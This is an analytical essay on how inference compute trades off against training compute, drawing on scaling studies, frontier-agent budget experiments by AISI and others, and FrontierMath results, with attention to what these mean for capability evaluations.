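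On multiple-choice programming questions, by contrast, a 3-billion-parameter reasoning model needed about ten times more inference compute to match a 7-billion-parameter short-answer model. Across several subjects, the answer format predicted how much reasoning helped better than the subject did. GPQA is multiple choice, so an exchange rate measured on it may understate the value of inference compute on open-ended tasks. But the study used pretrained base models and counted only fine-tuning as training compute, so it compares inference compute with model size more directly than with total training compute.

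### The exchange rate depends on the kind of training

Villalobos and Atkinson's language-model figures are for pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. The exchange rate is different for reinforcement learning (RL). Toby Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025) compared the slopes of two charts that OpenAI published with o1. A hundred times more inference compute raised accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%, while a hundred times more RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. By that measure, an OOM of inference compute has the same effect as nearly 2 OOMs of RL compute, so matching a hundredfold increase in inference would take about 10,000 times more RL compute.

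For pretraining, Ord takes from Jones and from Villalobos and Atkinson that 1,000 times more inference compute is worth 100 times more training compute, a rate of 0.67 orders of magnitude of training per order of magnitude of inference. Jones's own figure is more favourable to inference. It takes 15 times more inference to replace each tenfold increase in training, so replacing a hundredfold increase takes only 225 times more.

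The increase in total training compute implied by a rate of 2 depends on RL's share of the total. Suppose a developer spends 100 units of compute on pretraining and 1 on RL. Multiplying the RL compute by 100 raises the total from 101 to 200, or 0.3 OOMs, and on Ord's figures it helps as much as ten times more inference. Multiplying it by 100 again brings the same benefit but raises the total to 10,100, another 1.7 OOMs. The exchange rate in total training compute therefore rises from 0.3 to 1.7, while the rate for RL stays at 2. A legal threshold that counts all training FLOP alike would not account for this difference.

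Epoch AI thinks the evidence for Ord's rate is thin. The evidence rests on slopes read from a few points, and better algorithms can change those slopes. In one smaller experiment that Epoch AI cites, an improved RL method had more than twice the slope of a standard one.

### Budgeting training and inference together

A developer, unlike a user, can choose how to split compute between training and inference, and the best split depends on how many people will use the model. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* assumes that ten times as much training compute would let a model reach the same performance with a tenth of the inference compute. A company that uses 1 zettaFLOP (10²¹ operations) on training and 100 on all its inference could then use 10 on each instead, cutting its total from 101 to 20 with no change in performance.

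More generally, suppose β OOMs of training compute replace α OOMs of inference compute. A small move along the curve stops saving compute when β × training = α × inference is false in neither direction, which happens at a training share of

α / (α + β)

because at that point the compute added on one side equals the compute saved on the other. At a rate of 0.7, training should take 59% of the total, and at a rate of 0.5 it should take 67%. The result needs the rate to hold only near the company's current position, so it can't reveal how long the span is.

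Someone with a stolen or downloaded model doesn't have to pay for its training, and can use much more inference compute per task than the developer would. Villalobos and Atkinson expected companies to run their commercial models near the low-inference end of the tradeoff, which leaves room for a user with a few important tasks to get more out of them.

The Chinchilla rule leaves this out. It minimises pretraining error and, as *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out, takes no account of inference costs. Roberts and colleagues add repeated sampling to the calculation. They choose the number of parameters N, training tokens D and attempts k together, under two limits:

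6ND ≤ training budget, and 2Nk ≤ inference budget per token

With a fixed inference budget, halving a model's parameter count doubles the number of attempts it can make. The best model is therefore much smaller than the Chinchilla-optimal size and is trained on far more text per parameter.

Roberts and colleagues tested this on 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. With equal budgets, the best overtrained model beat the best Chinchilla-style model on all eight tasks. On a set of simple reasoning questions, a 37-million-parameter model trained on roughly 3,100 tokens per parameter reached 57.9% coverage, compared with 18.4% for a 901-million-parameter model. The inference budget allowed about 27 attempts by the small model and one by the large one. Overtrained models are harder to fine-tune, but they kept their lead after fine-tuning on all three tasks tested.

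Two models with the same training compute can therefore respond very differently to a larger inference budget. An evaluator who gives each model one attempt would probably rank the larger one higher, while a user with a fixed budget and a reliable way to check answers could get more from the smaller one. How far this applies to frontier models is uncertain, because all the models in the experiment had under a billion parameters and the tasks were simple.

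Roberts and colleagues fitted two formulas, which disagree about whether sampling has a ceiling. One extends the Chinchilla law for the prediction error, or loss:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

Here L is the average negative logarithm of the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and the other letters are fitted constants. More attempts shrink only the last term, so even unlimited sampling leaves the first three. Of those three, training can reduce only the terms in N and D.

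In this formula, going from one attempt to unlimited attempts lowers the loss by G. The span, which is the most training compute that sampling can replace, is therefore the extra training compute that would lower the single-attempt loss by G. Suppose the sum of the two training terms is proportional to training compute to the power −0.15. The span is then 0.8 OOMs if G is a quarter of that sum and 2 OOMs if G is half of it. If G is at least as large as the sum, no amount of training would let a single attempt match unlimited sampling.

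The other formula models how the chance of success varies between problems, using a smooth distribution that gives every problem a chance above zero. Coverage then approaches 100% as attempts increase for any model, however little it was trained. Both formulas favor heavy overtraining. When used to predict the results of newly trained models, the formula with a ceiling had an average error of 2.8%, and the one without had an average error of 8.4%. Those tests used small models and modest numbers of attempts, where a ceiling and a very slow rise are hard to tell apart.

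## Larger models against more inference on the hardest problems

An average exchange rate between inference and training compute can hide large differences between problems, because extra inference replaces training easily on some and barely at all on others. In August 2024, Snell and colleagues compared a small model using extra inference compute with a model about 14 times larger, and reported the results separately for easy and hard questions. Their models are now obsolete, but many later comparisons start from this one, and some retellings omit the results on the hard questions.

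### The experiment with PaLM 2

The small model was Google's PaLM 2-S*, and the test was 500 school competition problems from the MATH benchmark. Snell and colleagues chose mathematics because they expected extra inference to help most when a model already has the basic knowledge and has to reason from it. They sorted the questions into five levels of about 100 each by the model's success rate over 2,048 answers to each question, with level 5 being the hardest.

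Snell and colleagues used the extra compute in two ways. The first was search guided by a verifier that scores each step. One example is beam search, which keeps only the highest-scoring partial solutions and generates several continuations of each. The second was revision, in which the model reads up to four of its earlier answers and writes a new one. Existing models revised poorly when only prompted to, so the researchers fine-tuned theirs on sequences of wrong answers that ended in a right one. The fine-tuned model still turned about 38% of its correct answers back into wrong ones, so they used a verifier or a vote to choose the final answer from the whole sequence.

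The best method depended on difficulty. On levels 1 and 2, beam search got worse as the budget grew to 256 answers, apparently because it found solutions that the verifier scored too highly. Some of these ended in repetitive filler, and others were only a step or two long. On levels 3 and 4, beam search consistently beat best-of-N. On level 5, no search method made much progress. One long sequence of revisions worked best on easy questions, while harder ones often needed a mix of revisions and fresh starts. By picking the best method for each level, Snell and colleagues could outperform best-of-N with as little as a quarter of the compute.

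### What counts as equal compute

Snell and colleagues compared a small model with a larger one that used about 14 times more compute, both in training and for each token it generated. The larger model answered each question once, and the small model could use extra inference compute equal to the whole difference.

Suppose the small model has N parameters, trains on T tokens and writes I tokens over its lifetime. By the usual estimates it uses 6NT operations for training and 2NI for inference. A model M times larger, trained on the same data, uses M(6NT + 2NI). If the small model multiplies its inference by k, it uses 6NT + 2kNI. Setting the two totals equal gives

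k = M + 3(M − 1)/R, where R = I/T

The first term, M, accounts for the larger model's greater compute per token. The second is the training compute saved by using the small model, spread over all the tokens it will ever generate. When R is small, that saving is spread over few tokens, so each answer gets a lot of extra compute. As R grows very large, k falls towards M.

The conference version of the paper, *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Parameters* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2025), gives the size of the gaps. The table shows the small model's accuracy with revisions as a percentage above or below the larger model's. If the small model had 12% accuracy and the larger model 10%, the table would show +20%.

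| Inference tokens ÷ training tokens (R) | Small model's inference multiplied by (k) | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 | +21.6% | +27.8% | +11.8% |
| 0.79 | 63 | +16.7% | +3.5% | −11.9% |
| 22 | 16 | +5.4% | −24.3% | −37.2% |

Search did worse than revisions overall. On hard questions, it only tied with the larger model at R = 0.16 and was 52.9% behind at R = 22. Across both methods, extra inference generally worked better on the easier levels or at low R, while more pretraining usually worked better on levels 4 and 5 or at high R.

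### Cheaper or out of reach

Pretraining can come out ahead in this comparison for two reasons. The larger model may use less total compute over billions of queries, even though the small one could solve the same problems with more attempts. Or the small model's curve may be flat, so that no amount of extra inference would help. Only a flat curve limits someone who has a few important questions and a large compute budget.

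The table below gives two invented questions. One unit of compute is what the small model uses to produce one answer, and the larger model uses 14 units per answer. A perfect checker recognises correct answers.

| | Small model's success rate | Larger model's success rate | Average compute, small | Average compute, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | 2% | 50% | 50 | 28 |
| Question B | one in a billion | 1% | 1 billion | 1,400 |

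On question A, the larger model saves 22 units per solution, but training it takes an extra 13 times the small model's training compute. Training the 10-billion-parameter model from the earlier example took as much compute as generating 300 million answers. If that is the small model, the larger model's savings offset its extra training compute after about 180 million questions like A. A company that expects at least that many questions should train the larger model, while an attacker with one such question can make 50 attempts with the small one. On question B, even the attacker needs the larger model.

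The matching rule leads to the same conclusion. If a model trained on a trillion tokens and each answer takes 1,000, then R = 22 means 22 billion ordinary answers over the model's life, and R = 0.16 means 160 million. For someone with a single question, R is 10⁻⁹, and the small model could use 39 billion times its ordinary inference under the rule. No one would run that much, so the rule no longer sets the limit, and the result depends on whether the small model's accuracy is still rising at the most inference the user can run.

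These results suggest that extra inference can still help on hard questions. The small model's accuracy kept rising as its inference grew from 16 to 258 times the ordinary amount, which took it from far behind the larger model to ahead of it. At R = 22, then, the larger model won on these questions largely because it needed less compute.

The evidence for a limit comes mainly from level 5, where extra search made little difference. Snell and colleagues observed a plateau there with budgets of up to 256 answers, but they didn't prove that larger budgets wouldn't help. A model that gives 2,048 wrong answers to a question could still have a success rate of one in ten thousand on it, or one in a billion. The verifier may also have passed over correct answers, in which case a better verifier would have raised the score without further training the model.

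According to the paper's summary, pretraining is probably more effective on questions outside the model's capabilities "or under higher inference requirement". Because the sentence combines two reasons, readers can easily come away with a single claim, that training beats inference on hard problems. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, simplifies the result in the opposite direction, citing the experiment for the claim that smaller models can outperform larger ones on "difficult reasoning tasks". The survey adds that the gains depend on the task and the method, but doesn't mention that they nearly disappeared on the hardest questions.

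### What the design leaves open

Snell and colleagues tested one small model on one benchmark with about 100 questions per level, so a large relative gap on the hard levels can come from a difference of only a few questions. If the larger model solved ten questions in a level and the small one six, the gap would be −40%.

Several choices in the comparison favoured the small model. It was fine-tuned to revise its answers and had a verifier trained on its own solutions, while the larger model was a base model that answered once. The comparison used the true difficulty levels, which require an answer key, and did not count the compute used to generate the 2,048 answers that established them. A user with the larger model could also give it more than one attempt.

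The fixed training data probably favoured the small model too. Both models saw the same number of tokens, so all the extra training compute went into parameters. Under the Chinchilla rule, 14 times more training compute would go into a model with about 3.7 times more parameters and 3.7 times more data. If PaLM 2-S* was itself roughly balanced, this alternative would probably be stronger than the model in the test, and it would use about a quarter as much compute per token. The matching rule would then become

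k = 3.7 + 39/R

At R = 22, the small model could use only 5.5 times its ordinary inference compute, instead of 16 times. At R = 0.16, the change hardly matters, because almost all of the small model's inference budget comes from the compute saved on training.

Another problem with dividing questions into fifths is that every model has a "hardest fifth", however good it is. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, report that Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct answers 76.2% of the same 500 problems correctly more than 80% of the time. Most of level 4, its second-hardest fifth, would therefore be problems it solves that often. The paper instead uses fixed limits and calls a problem hard if the model's success rate is below 10%.

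Even a fixed cutoff for hard problems can group difficult ones with ones that are practically impossible. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) counts a question as hard if the model solved it in fewer than a quarter of 20 attempts. With 15 to 20 times more compute, accuracy on these questions rose 9.0 percentage points from 8.4%, roughly doubling. Accuracy rose 8.5 points on medium questions and 2.2 on easy ones. The paper concludes that extra compute is particularly valuable on harder problems, which seems to contradict Snell and colleagues' finding. But a model with an 8.4% success rate on a question needs only about 12 attempts on average to solve it. The two results are compatible if extra inference helps most on hard problems that the model sometimes solves, and very little on those it almost never does.

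### When the small model wins

Other researchers have found that small models clearly outperform larger ones at equal inference compute, mostly where answers are easy to check. In *The Larger the Better?*, Hassid, Remez and colleagues (2024) compared five programs from a 13-billion-parameter model with one from a 70-billion-parameter model, which takes about the same compute. When they used unit tests to choose among the five, the smaller model did better, by up to 15% across five tasks. When they ranked the programs without the tests, the smaller model's chosen program was worse than the larger model's single attempt.

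Brown and colleagues similarly compared the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. On GSM8K, MATH and formal proofs, the smaller model had higher coverage at every inference budget. On programming contests, the larger model was almost always the better choice.

Liu and colleagues gave small models up to 256 attempts or a verifier-guided search, and gave larger models one chain of reasoning. They report that a 1-billion-parameter model beat the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on MATH-500, a 3-billion-parameter model beat it on both MATH-500 and the 2024 AIME competition, and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model beat OpenAI's o1 on both tests.

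These results show how much a good verifier can add, but the parameter count of the model that writes the answers understates the compute used by the whole system. The largest of the seven verifiers had 72 billion parameters, and the others had 8 billion or fewer. A verifier uses about as much compute to read a token as a model of the same size uses to write one, so a 1-billion-parameter writer with a 72-billion-parameter verifier uses about 73 units of compute per token, compared with 405 for the largest Llama. If all answers are the same length, the small system would use about 30% less compute for four answers than the large model would for one. For 256 answers, it would use 46 times as much. Liu and colleagues report higher inference efficiency for the small models, but whether a particular system achieves it depends on the verifier and the number of answers.

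The 7-billion-parameter winner was also distilled from DeepSeek's much larger R1, so its training compute doesn't include what DeepSeek used to train R1. This doesn't matter to someone who downloads the model, but it weakens the result as evidence that inference compute replaces training compute.

Liu and colleagues also found that on AIME, coverage for small models (7 and 8 billion parameters) rose a lot with more attempts, while the accuracy of the chosen answers rose only moderately. The models were producing correct answers that their verifiers couldn't reliably identify.

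A bigger model doesn't always have more training compute behind it. Roberts and colleagues gave all their models the same training budget, and small models trained on far more text beat larger ones. The results can help a developer choose what size of model to train, but they don't compare extra training with extra inference. The best size varied by task. On six of the eight tasks, the best model had 37 million parameters and made about 27 attempts. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions where the top score was only 0.14%, the best model had 149 million parameters and made about seven attempts. One would expect this if harder tasks need better single attempts, but with scores this low the evidence is very weak.

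### Costs that small models don't escape

Comparisons that count only operations tend to overstate the efficiency of small models. *Kinetics* (Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also accounts for moving data in and out of memory. A language model stores values, called the KV cache, for every token it has read or written, and must reload them for each new token. On long texts, this reloading can take longer than the calculations with the model's parameters.

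Smaller models have smaller caches, but cache size falls much less than parameter count. Qwen3-0.6B, with 600 million parameters, needs a 3.5-gigabyte cache for a text of 32,000 tokens, almost three times the size of the model. Qwen3-32B has 53 times as many parameters but needs only 8 gigabytes for the same length of text. If loading the cache were the only constraint, the smaller model could generate about 2.3 tokens for each token from the larger one, which would allow about two attempts for each of the larger model's rather than 53.

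Sadhukhan and colleagues converted memory traffic into an equivalent number of operations and ran Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters on AIME problems. When they counted only operations, every model size was the best choice at some budget. When they included memory traffic, it was best to increase model size to about 14 billion parameters before spending compute on long reasoning or many attempts. This reduced the resources needed for a given accuracy by up to a factor of three. The threshold was about 7 billion parameters for the distilled R1 models, and it also depends on the hardware and on how a model stores its history.

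Only the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models were worth running for more than 10,000 tokens per answer. The smaller models may have stopped improving at that length, or improved too slowly to justify the extra compute. Comparing only the most accurate model at each compute budget can't distinguish between these possibilities, and an attacker with three times more compute needs to know which is true.

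Boizard and colleagues found a similar reversal in their fine-tuned Qwen models. Among models of the same size, those trained to reason at length beat those trained on short answers in 28 of 40 comparisons, but at equal compute, larger models with short answers won on most of the tests. On general multiple-choice questions, a 7-billion-parameter short-answer model needed a fifth of the fine-tuning compute of a 3-billion-parameter reasoning model to reach similar accuracy. As in *Kinetics*, the result concerns how much compute it takes to reach a given accuracy.

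### Two sizes of gpt-oss

OpenAI's gpt-oss models allow a cleaner comparison of training compute, because OpenAI released them on the same day and both reason before they answer. Training gpt-oss-120b took about nine times as much compute as training gpt-oss-20b, but running it takes only about 1.4 times as much per token. Ruiloba Portilla compared their scores at low, medium and high reasoning effort on several benchmarks.

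The larger model scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, it also gained 5.15 times more per added token than the smaller model. On tau2-bench, which tests agents that use tools to serve customers, the smaller model gained more per token. Ruiloba Portilla found that the larger model tended to have the advantage on benchmarks that Epoch AI rates as harder. He suggests that the smaller model is capable enough to score well on some easier problems.

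After adjusting for the compute each token uses, the larger model's advantage falls from 5.15 times per token to about 3.6 times per unit of compute. The 5.15 figure also comes from straight lines through three points, and a straight-line fit favours a model that writes less. Suppose one model gains 5 percentage points when it goes from 10,000 to 20,000 tokens, and another gains 5 points when it goes from 50,000 to 100,000. Both gain the same amount from doubling their tokens, but the first gains five times as much per token. This could explain part of the difference on SciCode.

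The tau2-bench result also has more than one explanation. The larger model starts from a higher score, so it may have fewer solvable problems left.

If the SciCode result holds up, it is evidence against replacing training with inference on hard tasks. Ruiloba Portilla writes that inference substitutes for training "most effectively on harder, longer-horizon tasks", and cites the larger model's steeper gains there. But steeper gains for the larger model mean that training makes extra inference more valuable on such a task, so giving both models the same extra tokens widens the gap the smaller model has to close.

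The comparison doesn't show whether the smaller model could match the larger one if given far more inference compute. The three effort settings cover a narrow range, and a benchmark's average score mixes problems the smaller model sometimes solves with ones it may never solve. Answering the question would require giving the smaller model thousands of attempts at each problem that only the larger model solves.

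## What large budgets buy from frontier agents

Most of the models in the comparisons so far were small and most of their answers were short, but frontier agents can run for millions of tokens. The broadest test of what such budgets add is the June 2026 study by McFadyen and colleagues. Agents were still improving at the largest budget on some benchmarks, but on others they stopped improving before using 1% of it.

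### Seven benchmarks under similar rules

The study covers 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026. Six of them, three generations each from Anthropic and OpenAI, attempted five benchmarks. TerminalBench consists of command-line tasks, SWE-Bench Pro of changes to real software projects, FrontierMath of research-level mathematics problems, and Humanity's Last Exam of expert questions from many fields. HealthBench scores medical advice against doctors' criteria. McFadyen and colleagues added earlier AISI data on two cyber tests. Ten models attempted 71 self-contained security challenges, and five attempted The Last Ones, the simulated network attack.

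Token budgets per run ranged from 5 million on Humanity's Last Exam to 100 million on The Last Ones, with 50 million on the cyber challenges. When the text of a run passed 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary. On the five main benchmarks, the model could submit up to 999 answers per run, but a second model ended the run after three submissions in a row that meant the same thing.

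Each model ran ten times on each task in these five benchmarks. In five of those runs, it received feedback after every submission on whether the answer was correct or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned. In the other five runs, it received only a message that its answer had been saved. In the cyber tests, each model ran five times per task and always received feedback on whether it had succeeded.

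A run counted as a success if any submission was correct, even if the model later replaced it. This is generous to a model without feedback, because a user wouldn't know which answer to keep. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks, though not on SWE-Bench Pro. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse.

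### Which curves were still rising

To decide whether a curve had reached a plateau, McFadyen and colleagues calculated

g = [score at the full budget − score at half the budget] / log₁₀ 2

Dividing the gain from the last doubling by log₁₀ 2, about 0.3, gives g, the gain per tenfold increase. A curve counted as flat if g was below 1 percentage point, which means the last doubling added less than 0.3 points.

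By this rule, all ten models were still improving on the cyber challenges at 50 million tokens, and all six were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million. On HealthBench, all six levelled off within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while later ones mostly kept improving. On The Last Ones, the oldest and newest of the five models levelled off, probably because the oldest could get no further and the newest had already completed most of the 32 steps.

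The rule sets a low bar for "still improving". With 71 cyber challenges and five runs each, one success is worth 0.28 points, so a model passes with two successes in the second half of the budget. On FrontierMath, where the study used only 12 problems, one success is enough. A model that passes could be gaining 2 points or 15 per tenfold increase in budget, and those rates lead to very different extrapolations for a budget a thousand times larger.

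The next table shows the average gain from raising each benchmark's usual budget to the largest one in the study. The last column divides that gain by the number of tenfold increases in tokens.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Gain (percentage points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
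| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that raising budgets above the usual level adds little on either software benchmark. For TerminalBench, this is mostly because the usual budget was already close to the largest one tested. Its gain per tenfold increase in tokens is nearly as large as FrontierMath's, but the budget rose only 1.4-fold, which is a weak basis for any trend. AISI's July 2026 post on the same work gives a gain of about 25% on software tasks because it uses 1 million tokens as the baseline. The usual budgets are also partly estimates, since 42 of the 61 published sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked didn't state a token limit.

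The FrontierMath figure is the least certain in the table. Solving one more problem in every run adds 8.3 points to a model's score, and the problems are public, so newer models may have seen them in training.

HealthBench's flat curve is harder to explain. The models may lack medical knowledge that more thinking can't supply, the grader may be unable to recognise better answers, or the software may not suit the task. McFadyen and colleagues don't choose between these explanations.

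### Second answers and fresh starts

Letting a model submit more than once raised the score on all five main benchmarks, by between 6.4 percentage points (FrontierMath) and 17.3 (Humanity's Last Exam). On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was correct and 9.3 when it wasn't, because the grader supplied information that the model lacked. A researcher with an open question usually has no such grader, so the lower figure is a better guide to what they would gain.

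HealthBench scores rose by 14.2 points with repeated answers but by only 0.3 with a larger budget. These results may be compatible, because models made 90% of the larger gain within three answers, which may have fit within the usual 16,000 tokens. The analysis of repeated answers also counted only whether an answer's score passed a cutoff, so a slightly better answer could turn a failure into a success.

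Many runs ended long before the budget ran out. On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, 92–100% of unsolved runs stopped because the model kept giving the same answer. A larger token budget alone would not have changed those results, though different software might have. On TerminalBench, 39% of the failed runs with feedback used the whole budget.

The same number of tokens can also be split across several shorter runs. McFadyen and colleagues compared one run at the full budget with ten runs at a tenth of it, and counted a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. Ten short runs raised the score from 50.1% to 78.4% on HealthBench and from 41.7% to 60.6% on Humanity's Last Exam. On FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, they added only 2.8 points, and they overtook the single long run only near the largest budget. If an agent needs 5 million tokens to finish a task, it cannot finish in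 any of ten runs limited to 1 million each.

On all five benchmarks, newer models gained less from splitting the budget into ten short runs. One reason is that they solve more tasks in a single run, which leaves fewer for the other nine to add. But on FrontierMath, three of the four newest models scored lower with ten short runs than with one long run, which having less room to improve can't explain. These models seem to benefit more from longer runs. The evidence is thin, with 12 problems and six models, but it is a reason not to use many short attempts to estimate what a newer agent can do.

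### Reach, efficiency and reliability

A newer model can score higher than an older one at the same budget because it solves tasks the older one never solved, solves the same tasks more often, or needs fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues measured these separately as reach, reliability and efficiency. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two independent runs, which excludes lucky single successes. For tasks within a model's reach, reliability is the share of runs in which it solves them, and efficiency is the number of output tokens it needs to solve them.

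Newer models had greater reach on all six benchmarks in this analysis, which excluded The Last Ones because it is a single task. The increase was largest on FrontierMath and the cyber challenges. On those two and TerminalBench, it came mainly from harder tasks. Reliability improved on every benchmark except HealthBench. Newer models needed fewer tokens on four benchmarks, with no clear change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. Tasks that only newer models solve tend to be harder and take more tokens, which could have hidden some efficiency gains, but the results were much the same when the comparison was limited to tasks that every model could solve.

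The measures of reach and reliability overlap. Suppose training raises a model's chance of solving a task from 10% to 50% per run. With five runs, the chance of at least two successes rises from 8% to 81%, so the task will usually count as newly within reach even though the older model could already solve it one time in ten. An increase in reach therefore shows that the newer model can do in a few runs what the older one rarely did with the same budget, but it doesn't prove that the older model had hit a ceiling.

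AISI reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark. An evaluator who tests only the newest model may therefore miss something an older one can do.

### Longer tasks need more tokens

Part of the gain from a large budget comes from having enough tokens to finish a long task. For its July post, AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed for a task with the time a skilled person would take, using 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own cyber tasks. Tokens rose as a power of human time, with an exponent between about 0.7 and 1.0, so doubling the human time multiplied the tokens by about 1.6 to 2.

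AISI also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long one. These rise faster than the fitted exponent allows. With an exponent of 1, an hour-long task would need 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, but the round figures imply about a thousand times as many. The Last Ones, a 20-hour task, takes 30 million tokens, or 1.5 million per hour. At that rate, a 40-hour week would take 60 million. Some long tasks do use far more. AISI cites a model that used up to a billion tokens to rebuild software that would have taken an engineer weeks.

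Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates budgets that cover a longer task from budgets that make up for missing ability. Suppose a model can do any task that takes a person up to eight hours, but no longer ones, and needs 1.5 million tokens per hour of human work. On a benchmark with tasks from 15 minutes to 64 hours, its score will rise with every doubling of the budget up to 12 million tokens, then stop. For a two-hour task, a budget beyond 3 million tokens doesn't help, even though the benchmark average is still rising.

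In practice, the change is more gradual. Redwood Research expects the number of tokens a model needs to grow in proportion to task length at first, then faster and faster as tasks approach the limit of the model's ability. A better model would need slightly fewer tokens, and its token use would stay proportional for longer tasks. Redwood's graph of this uses invented data, so the shape is a hypothesis, though AISI's results on human time and reach fit it well.

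AISI also measured how the budget changes a model's 80% time horizon, the length of task, in human time, that it completes 80% of the time. On cyber tasks, raising the budget twentyfold, from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, made the horizon six or seven times longer. It rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours for one recent model, and from about 2 hours to 14 hours at the frontier.

Progress also looked faster with the larger budget because the newest models gained the most from it. The Decoder reports that the frontier horizon doubled every 40–50 days at 50 million tokens, compared with 67–91 days at 2.5 million. A safety team that keeps its test budget fixed will underestimate each new model by more than it underestimated the previous one.

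### What one success costs

METR (2026) points out that a model's score at high spending is well defined only if the score levels off as spending rises. An evaluator can instead fix a target score and measure the cost of reaching it, but that cost is defined only if the model can reach the target.

Irregular, AISI's partner in its earlier cyber study, proposed measuring cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. In that study, AISI and Irregular found that this cost fell and then rose as they increased the budget on difficult challenges. Almost every run ends too early on a small budget, while much of a very large budget goes to runs in which the agent has already made a fatal mistake or met a problem it can't solve.

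The made-up figures below show the same pattern.

| Token limit per run | Average cost per run | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | $0.40 | 1% | $40 |
| 10 million | $2 | 10% | $20 |
| 50 million | $10 | 25% | $40 |

An evaluator who picks the budget with the lowest cost per success will stop at 10 million tokens and record a success rate of 10%. For the price of one long run, someone who needs only one success and can recognise it could make five independent runs at that limit. The five runs have a 41% chance of producing at least one success, compared with 25% for the long run.

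Restarting an agent after 10 million tokens doesn't help if the task always takes more than that. AISI found that agents solved about 8% of its tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The budget with the lowest average cost per success is therefore a good guide to efficient spending, but a poor guide to the hardest task a model can solve.

The study also found that until late 2025, extra budget mostly raised costs, because models lost track of their work or couldn't recover from failures. Models released from November 2025 onwards made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. The change could reflect compute extrapolation or simply training on longer tasks.

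### A mathematics benchmark that ran out of problems

A new model generation can score higher at every inference budget, while a larger budget moves a single model along its existing curve. The best-documented case is Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of 50 problems that can take a specialist days. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), from the Chinese outlet QbitAI, puts the best score at about 5% when Tier 4 launched in July 2025. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro later solved 13% in one attempt and 17% in two. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro.

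GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% on a corrected set in September 2026, according to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds the figure to 98%. The score corresponds to 40 of the 41 non-public problems. henry says Astra has since solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved.

Not all of this rise came from better models. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that Epoch raised its token limit tenfold in November 2025 because models increasingly ran into it. The problems also changed in June 2026, when a revision corrected 12 of the 50 and removed 7, as Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports. If all 19 had been impossible to get right as written, a perfect model would have scored 62% on the old set, and GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% would have meant solving about 60% of the sound problems. Corrections could therefore explain a good part of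 the jump from 38% to 97.6%, but not the rise from 5%.

Repeated attempts by earlier models didn't come close to Astra's result. In late 2025, Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on FrontierMath 32 times and concluded that another 100 attempts wouldn't uncover many more solutions. It then pooled these runs with dozens by other models. *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* estimates that even across all these models, the share of problems solved would level off below 70%. Flaws in the test caused some of that gap, since the later revision addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems. But within a year, a single model had solved nearly all of the hardest tier.

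This is good evidence that a new generation can score above the level where repeated sampling of an old one stalls. It doesn't give an exchange rate between inference and training compute, because the generations also differ in data, training methods and length of practice tasks. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and could see 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems in the original set. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 55% on the problems OpenAI couldn't see and 25% on those it could, so there was no sign that access had inflated its score.

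Progress in mathematics doesn't carry over evenly to other fields. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record of 170 for mathematics on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, which combines many benchmarks. It scored 164 for software engineering, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. An evaluator who sees a ceiling move in one field still has to test the others.

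### Sixty-eight open problems

With Tier 4 nearly exhausted, the next test uses problems that nobody had solved. The twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of them. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues them, chose 68 that were open in August 2026 and that he considered important and difficult. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language for proofs that a program can check, so guessing earns no credit.

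Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports the first results. Each model had one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

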